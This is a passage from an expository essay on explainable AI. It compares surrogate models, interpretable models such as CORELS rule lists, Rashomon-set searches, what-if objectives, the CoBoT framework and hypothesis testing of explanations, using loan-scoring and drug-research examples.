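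Woodward treats explanatory virtues as at most a guide to which explanations are worth investigating. He also denies that a list of virtues can replace an account of explanation, partly because nobody has defined simplicity or unification clearly enough. He would compare explanations by the what-if questions they answer.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo's Bayesian formula lets us separate the virtues that bear on truth from those that may not. Descriptiveness and co-explanation are parts of the likelihood, so they count as evidence. Simplicity doesn't depend on the data and enters through the prior, the probability someone gives an explanation before seeing the evidence. So it is a sign of truth only if there is reason to expect the truth to be simple.

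Researchers could investigate whether a certain kind of training tends to produce neural networks that follow simple rules. Without evidence that it does, a surrogate's simplicity is no reason to think it describes the network correctly. The one-line income surrogate, for example, was wrong about what the postcode network used.

### When virtues conflict

In a hypothetical example, two analysts fit surrogate models to the same loan network. One builds a decision tree with 60 leaves, or end points, that agrees with the network on 970 of 1,000 applicants. The other writes a list of four rules that agrees on 910.

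Anyone who combines fidelity and simplicity into one score has to decide how many errors an extra leaf or rule must prevent to be worth adding. The tree has 56 more leaves than the list has rules, and it makes 60 fewer errors. It scores better than the list if each extra leaf has to prevent only one error, but worse if each has to prevent two.

Testing more applicants changes the result. With 10,000 applicants and the same percentages, the tree would make 600 fewer errors, enough to justify its size even if each extra leaf had to prevent ten. AIC works the same way because its penalty for each parameter is fixed however many cases there are. With enough data, the larger model will score better if it really fits better. But a tree with 60 leaves is just as hard to remember after an analyst tests another 9,000 applicants on it.

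The choice also depends on what people want to know. An applicant who asks why the network refused her only has to follow one path through the tree, which takes about six questions if the tree is balanced. If she wants to compare ways of getting the loan, she has to look at other branches, and the list is easier to use. An auditor with a computer can handle 60 leaves and may prefer the tree because it makes fewer errors.

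The percentages don't measure everything that matters. If most of the list's errors concern self-employed people, the list is a poor explanation for a self-employed applicant. If the tree relies on inputs that the network ignores, the list may be better than the tree for answering what-if questions, despite its lower fidelity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers with different goals will make different trade-offs. They suggest looking for explanations where improving any one virtue would mean worsening another. This would rule out a tree with 60 leaves and 90 percent fidelity, because the list is simpler and closer to the network, but it doesn't settle the choice between the list and the original tree.

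In *Causal History, Statistical Relevance, and Explanatory Power*, Kinney proposes a measure of explanatory power based on the premises that a causal explanation is more powerful the more of an effect's causal history it includes, and the better its cause predicts the effect. He proves that only one family of functions satisfies both premises. Predictive success would then be part of explanatory power but not all of it. Someone who needs a short answer might reject the first premise, because a full causal history can be very long.

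### What people like and what helps them

Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe psychology experiments on which explanations people prefer, in which participants diagnosed aliens with invented diseases. The participants' choices fitted a rule that, much like the hv score, rewards an explanation for accounting for the symptoms and subtracts a fixed penalty for being elaborate.

People don't always prefer explanations with wider scope. In another experiment, participants considered why a woman painted her nails in the shower. They tended to prefer "she is afraid of spilling nail polish on her antique bathroom rug" to the explanation that she was obsessive-compulsive, which would also have explained many other things she might do.

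Maruf and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of explaining the predictions of a logistic regression model, in a study that Zukerman summarises. A unifying explanation might be that the model rated a car acceptable because it had four doors and a large boot, and that the model accepted 70 of 80 such cars. A conservative explanation was meant to make the prediction less surprising, for example by explaining why a feature that seemed important had no effect. People liked the two about equally and gave them similar ratings for completeness, for helping them understand the AI, for avoiding unnecessary information and for making them want to act on the prediction. These ratings don't measure whether people could use the explanations to predict the model's output for another car.

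Other researchers have tested what people can do with an explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and people saw either how it calculated its prediction or only the result. The researchers measured how well people could predict the model's output, how far their own estimates differed from it, and whether they noticed its mistakes.

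People who could see how the two-feature model worked were best at predicting its output. But seeing how a model worked made people worse at correcting its large errors on unusual apartments, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. A bank that wants its staff to catch a network's mistakes should therefore test whether an explanation helps them do that, not only whether they can follow it.

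Even small models can be hard to use. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues found that skilled participants who were given the parameters of small logistic regression models could not reliably reproduce what the models did. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve, so the same change in an input can have different effects on the probability. For example, adding 0.5 to the total raises a probability of 50 percent to 62 percent, but raises a probability of 90 percent only to 94 percent. Counting a model's parameters therefore isn't enough to tell whether people can reason with it.

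The type of explanation matters too. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports a study in which 286 people got either no explanation or explanations of several types, including decision trees, lists of important features, similar past cases and descriptions of what would have changed the output. The study measured opinions and performance, and found benefits from these descriptions and shortcomings in confidence scores. Van der Waa and colleagues had found such descriptions no better than no explanation. The systems and tasks differed, so neither result shows that one type is best in general.

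People may also read too much into individual cases. Chromik and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw several local explanations tried to work out general rules from them, and usually got the rules wrong. This is a reason for explanations to include a general rule, as long as they also specify which cases it covers.

Xuan (2023) found that people were more likely to misinterpret highly comprehensible explanations. They applied what they had learned too widely and were overconfident about conclusions that the explanations did not support. A researcher who asked people only which explanation was clearest could therefore choose the one they were most likely to misread.

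## How to build models for explanation

A modeller who wants more than accuracy or fidelity can use one readable model for both prediction and explanation, optimize a surrogate for a different goal, keep revising a surrogate as new cases arrive, or treat explanations as hypotheses to test.

| Approach | What she optimises | What she can rely on | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One readable model | Accuracy, within limits on size or form | The explanation is the model, so it is faithful | Time and expertise, sometimes accuracy |
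| A surrogate with extra terms | A weighted mix of fidelity, simplicity and correct what-if answers | Good answers to the kinds of question she scored | Extra queries or experiments, and a choice of weights |
| A "scientific theory" of the opaque model | A match with every recorded output, then usefulness | Agreement with the whole record | Storage and constant revision |
| Explanations as hypotheses | Success in tests that rival explanations would fail | Only as much as the tests have supported | New experiments |

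### One readable model for both jobs

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that when a lot is at stake, as in bail or medical decisions, people should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She calls a model interpretable if its builders have restricted its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject. For example, they might limit it to a few rules or force the predicted risk to rise with a certain input.

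One of her arguments against surrogates is that nobody can trust the explanations of a surrogate that agrees with the opaque model 90 percent of the time, because it is wrong the other 10 percent. This conclusion is too strong, because an analyst can run both models on a given applicant and discard the explanation if they disagree.

Rudin's stronger argument is that a surrogate can agree with a model for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model uses people's age and criminal record to predict whether they will be arrested again. Age and criminal record were both correlated with race in all of Rudin's datasets, so a surrogate could match the model fairly well by predicting arrest for black people, even though the model does not use race. Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a reoffending score whose formula is secret. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's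 scores and concluded that they depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so the race term may only have compensated for the linear model's poor fit.

As an alternative, she offers a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data from Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
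2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list has about the same true and false positive rates as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts. It is also less vulnerable to clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

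This is a good reason not to buy COMPAS, but weaker evidence that simple models can match complex ones. Rudin herself says that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The list also explains only its own predictions, not why young men are arrested more often.

### Searching among equally accurate models

Rudin's more general reason for optimism is model multiplicity. She argues that if many models predict about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) object that this argument assumes, without proof, that the set of nearly best models is usually large and that large sets contain simple models. They add that a simple model may exist but take too long to find, since even finding the best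 decision tree is computationally hard.

Researchers have since made the search much faster for small decision trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists the nearly best trees in order of quality, so users can start with the best and look for one that is small enough, is fair enough or uses the facts they require. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) finds almost all of these trees using far less time and memory than earlier methods.

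Earlier methods also required modellers to turn every number into yes-or-no questions, such as "is income above £30,000?", before the search. If they chose too few cut-off points, they could miss good trees and important inputs. *ArborEnum* (2026) introduced the first algorithm that uses the order of the numbers and still finds every nearly best tree.

A list like this lets people use knowledge that the data don't contain. A search for accurate trees, using weather records from days when nobody touched the barometer, would find some that use the needle and others that use the air pressure. A forecaster who knows that the needle doesn't affect the weather could reject the trees that use it without losing any accuracy. But the explanation would come from her knowledge of the weather, and the search would only show her which accurate trees were consistent with that knowledge.

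The search also doesn't settle Rudin's dispute with Crook and colleagues. It finds trees nearly as accurate as the best small tree, but a neural network might be much more accurate than any of them.

### When readability costs accuracy

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, still presents the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as a general trend. Rudin calls it a "myth" that this trade-off is necessary. She points out that a well-known chart of it, from the American defence research agency DARPA, is not based on data and has no units on its axes.

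For tables of meaningful facts, such as people's ages and incomes, readable models tend to be only slightly less accurate than opaque ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which trees and rule lists were only somewhat less accurate than opaque models. It also describes a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off between readability and accuracy.

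Some newer designs lose very little accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network built to be interpretable. It matched all the opaque models on two datasets and was slightly less accurate than the best of them on a third.

The choice of readable model matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting a number, the usual leaders were the explainable boosting machine, which adds up curves, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. For sorting cases into two classes, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics gave little indication of which would win. A modeller who finds one readable method less accurate than a neural network therefore can't conclude that readability is to blame.

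Comparisons on a fixed dataset can also overstate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included notes on cables from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Readable models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

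Crook and colleagues note that researchers spent decades designing features by hand for image and language tasks, and that networks did far better when they learned their own. People recognise faces and understand sentences easily, but they can't write down how they do it in terms of pixels or pieces of words. Rudin argues that some kinds of interpretability are possible even for images without losing accuracy. That may be true, but the resulting model may be interpretable in a much weaker sense than a list of four rules is.

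Crook and colleagues also want to compare models developed with equal effort. If one team spends six months refining a readable model, we should compare it with an opaque model that another team has spent six months improving and analyzing. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce very small models took significantly longer to train.

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid organisations from using an opaque model when an equally accurate readable one exists. A milder rule would make them report how accurate readable models are. The milder rule seems a sensible place to start, because the accuracy lost by using a readable model varies so much between tasks.

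### Rewarding a surrogate for what-if answers

When a bank has to keep its opaque network, its analysts can still change what they reward a surrogate for. The usual objective adds a penalty for size to a measure of mismatch:

score(g) = average of (f(x) − g(x))² + λ × size(g)

Here *f* is the network, *g* is the surrogate, and the average is over recorded cases *x*. Lower scores are better. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much complexity raises the score. CORELS minimises a similar score, with prediction errors in place of the mismatch. Rudin explains that with λ set to 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point.

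Neither term rewards the surrogate for saying correctly what the network would do if an input changed. To do that, the analyst can add a third term:

μ × average of [(f(x′) − f(x)) − (g(x′) − g(x))]²

Each x′ is a copy of a case with one input changed. The term compares how much the change moves the network's output with how much it moves the surrogate's, and μ (mu) is the weight given to this comparison.

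The network that used only postcodes shows what difference the term makes. The analyst has two surrogates. One is the straight line based on income, and the other is a map that divides the postcodes into five equal bands, from lowest score to highest, and gives the average prediction for each. Suppose the postcode scores follow a bell curve. To create the what-if questions, she gives each applicant the income of another applicant chosen at random, and then does the same with postcodes. The errors below are fractions of the variance in the network's outputs:

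| | Income line | Postcode map |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch on past applicants | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Error when only income changes | 1.96 | 0 |
| Error when only the postcode changes | 2.00 | 0.21 |
| Average what-if error | 1.98 | 0.10 |

If she considers the line and the map equally simple, the line is the better choice when μ is zero, and the map is better once μ is above about 0.04. Even a small reward for what-if answers is therefore enough to rule out a surrogate that identifies the wrong input.

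The data don't determine what μ should be. If the bank only wants to estimate how many of next month's applicants the network will accept, μ should be zero and the line is the better tool. An applicant who expects a pay rise cares about the second row of the table, while someone who plans to move house cares about the third. The average in the last row gives both questions equal weight.

How heavily to penalise complexity also depends on who will use the explanation. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, discuss the philosopher Anders Søgaard's proposal to minimise a weighted sum of a surrogate's size and its mismatch with the original model. They point out that an engineer looking for a fault needs more detail than someone deciding whether to trust a single prediction. Crook and colleagues similarly suggest that a court might put more weight on explainability and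 a hospital more on performance. A bank could test which surrogate helps people most, but it would first have to choose which people and which questions to include in the test.

The measures can also mislead. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether common quality measures detected the damage. The damaged explanations scored better than the intact ones on two measures of simplicity. A modeller who puts too much weight on simplicity could therefore favour damaged explanations.

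Anyone with access to a network can easily answer what-if questions about it by querying it. One way is to draw a partial dependence curve. For income, an analyst sets every applicant's income to £20,000, leaves everything else unchanged and averages the network's predictions, then repeats this for other incomes. For the postcode network, the income curve would be flat.

Selbæk and Hammer prove that if a network's inputs are independent of each other, adding up these curves matches the network as closely as any sum of one-input curves can. The best-matching surrogate of this kind then also gives the average effect of setting each input. When inputs are correlated, as incomes and postcodes are, this guarantee no longer holds, and the analyst may have to choose between a surrogate that closely matches the network and one that accurately shows the effect of changing an input.

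If the target is the world, querying the network doesn't help. The third term would have to compare the model's answers with what happens when someone actually changes borrowers' circumstances, for example by adding to the savings of randomly chosen borrowers. Modellers sometimes build a causal assumption into the model's form instead, as when researchers limited a network that predicts orbits to two past positions, but they then need evidence for the assumption.

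### A theory that must fit every record

A weighted score lets a surrogate make some mistakes in return for being simple. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, the proposal based on constructive empiricism, allows no mistakes on recorded cases. Bas van Fraassen, the philosopher who developed constructive empiricism, held that scientists who accept a theory commit to using it and to revising it when it fails. In his view, if two theories fit equally well, scientists can choose the more useful one without taking its usefulness as a sign of truth.

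Applying this to an opaque model requires a record of the model's inputs and outputs, a chosen kind of surrogate, a procedure for building and revising the surrogate, the current surrogate, and documentation that lets outsiders check the other four. People with different questions then consult the same surrogate rather than running separate methods that may contradict each other.

An algorithm called CoBoT puts the idea into practice with rules in the form of boxes. For a bank, one box might be "debts of 40 to 55 percent of income and no more than one missed payment: refuse". CoBoT handles each new case as follows:

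1. It records the network's output and uses LIME to find up to three inputs that did most to support that output.
2. If it has no boxes for that combination of inputs, it creates one that contains only the new case.
3. If it has boxes but the case falls outside them, it tries to stretch a box with the same output. If that would contradict earlier cases, it creates a new box.
4. If the case falls inside a box with a different output, it breaks up the box and sorts its cases into other boxes or new ones.
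5. If two cases have the same values for the selected inputs but different outputs, it allows one more input per rule and rebuilds everything from the record.

If the bank's network refused someone with one missed payment and debts of 58 percent, CoBoT would try to stretch the box to 58 percent. If the network accepted someone with no missed payments and debts of 45 percent, CoBoT would break up the box, provided LIME had picked the same two inputs.

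*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* reports a test on a small network that uses seven measurements to sort abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three classes. After 4,177 cases, CoBoT had 20 boxes that fitted every recorded output, and only 187 cases had required a revision. This partly answers the objection that a table of past outputs would fit the record just as well. The table would have 4,177 rows, and the framework lets people prefer the 20 boxes because they are easier to use.

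However, much of the explanation may come from LIME rather than the boxes. The 20 boxes cover 16 combinations of inputs, so at least 12 combinations have only one box. In those, all the recorded cases got the same output, so the combination LIME picked is enough to identify the class. LIME picks it after the network has answered, to explain that answer. The boxes are therefore less of an independent theory of the network than one might expect from their number. LIME can also select different inputs when it is rerun, which would send the same snail to a different set of boxes.

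The network classified only 64 percent of the abalone correctly, and the boxes reproduce its mistakes, so they explain the network rather than the abalone themselves.

An earlier version of the framework, in Müller, Toborek and colleagues' *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, also required the surrogate to predict the network's outputs well on new cases. It used LIME because a match with the outputs doesn't show how the network reasons. The 2026 version makes no claim about that reasoning and gives no guarantee for cases outside the record. It also assumes that the network never changes, so if the bank retrains its network, it has to start a new theory.

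The strict standard is most useful when the record includes unusual cases. The income line doesn't match past applicants exactly, but a more flexible surrogate based on income might fit all of them. If an analyst then changed one applicant's income and nothing else, and recorded the network's output, that surrogate would fail to match it, and the rules would require her to revise it. However, the framework doesn't require her to run this test.

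### Explanations as hypotheses

Scientists who want to learn about the world need tests that go beyond the network's outputs. Boge and Mosig (2025) argue in *Put it to the Test* that an explanation method's output can suggest a hypothesis about the world, which scientists should then test like any other. They follow Douglas in requiring explanations to yield new predictions, and add that these predictions should distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals.

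They use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains some evidence E:

power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

The power of a hypothesis H ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose H and one rival are equally likely to begin with, and the evidence has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.1 if the rival is true. The probability of H rises to 0.9 if the evidence appears and falls to 0.1 if it doesn't, so the power of H is 0.8 and the rival's is −0.8. If the evidence were 0.9 probable under both, each would have a power of zero and the test couldn't help us choose between them, just as we can't choose between the two barometer forecasters by comparing them on days when nobody touches the needle.

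Their best example comes from drug research. Some compounds act on one protein in the body and others on two. Feldmann and colleagues trained random forests to tell these compounds apart, then used Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates, to find which atoms mattered most. In several compounds that the forests classified as acting on two proteins, the highlighted atoms formed a caffeine molecule. A few compounds contained caffeine but acted on only one protein, and the forests misclassified almost all of these, which suggests that their predictions relied on caffeine.

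This led to the hypothesis that caffeine, as part of a larger molecule, causes the compound to act on both proteins. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found a 2008 study in which a different group of molecules containing caffeine also acted on both.

Boge and Mosig conclude that a connection with caffeine is the only reasonable explanation left, which is too strong a claim. A search for supporting studies can miss compounds that don't fit, and the compounds the forests got wrong show that caffeine alone isn't enough. They propose better tests, such as altering the caffeine part of a molecule to see whether the molecule still acts on both proteins, or comparing a varied group of compounds that contain caffeine with a varied group that don't.

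Even so, the caffeine case goes further than two cancer studies they discuss. In one, Schuhmacher and colleagues used a heat map to find where a network detected tumours in a tissue image, then stained the tissue to check. The stain confirmed that the network was detecting tumours, but they learned nothing new about cancer. In the other, heat maps highlighted tissue that doctors already associated with a particular tumour type. The doctors needed the known mechanism to interpret the maps, so the maps couldn't also be a new test of it.

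### When explanation methods agree

Experiments are expensive, so researchers may first want to check whether an explanation depends on the method that produced it. Schuster and Boge propose two requirements. First, each method must be robust by itself, meaning it gives similar explanations for similar cases or models and different explanations for different ones. Second, several methods that answer the same question must agree, within a tolerance that depends on the context.

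Popular explanation methods often fail. Some saliency maps look much the same whether the network is trained or has random weights. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog produces almost identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Such a map may show which parts of the image the network uses, but it can't explain why the network assigned one label rather than the other. Schuster and Boge cite some studies in which SHAP and LIME rarely agreed.

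Schuster and Boge accept that methods can agree and all be wrong, so they require each one to be robust first. This rules out methods that give the same explanation for everything, but it doesn't rule out an error that several good methods share. For example, several surrogates for the postcode network that all leave out postcodes could be robust and agree with each other, and still be wrong about income.

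Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being mistaken. Schuster and Boge therefore compare only methods with the same goal, but even two methods that both claim to explain a single prediction can answer different questions. For example, one might show how the prediction responds to small changes in the input, and the other how it responds to large ones.

Schuster and Boge's argument is conceptual, and they say researchers still need to find out how often explanations that meet the requirements are correct. Researchers could test this on networks whose workings they already know, such as one built to use only postcodes. For an unfamiliar network, adding another explanation method helps little if it fails in the same way as the others, but changing an input and rerunning the network can expose the error.
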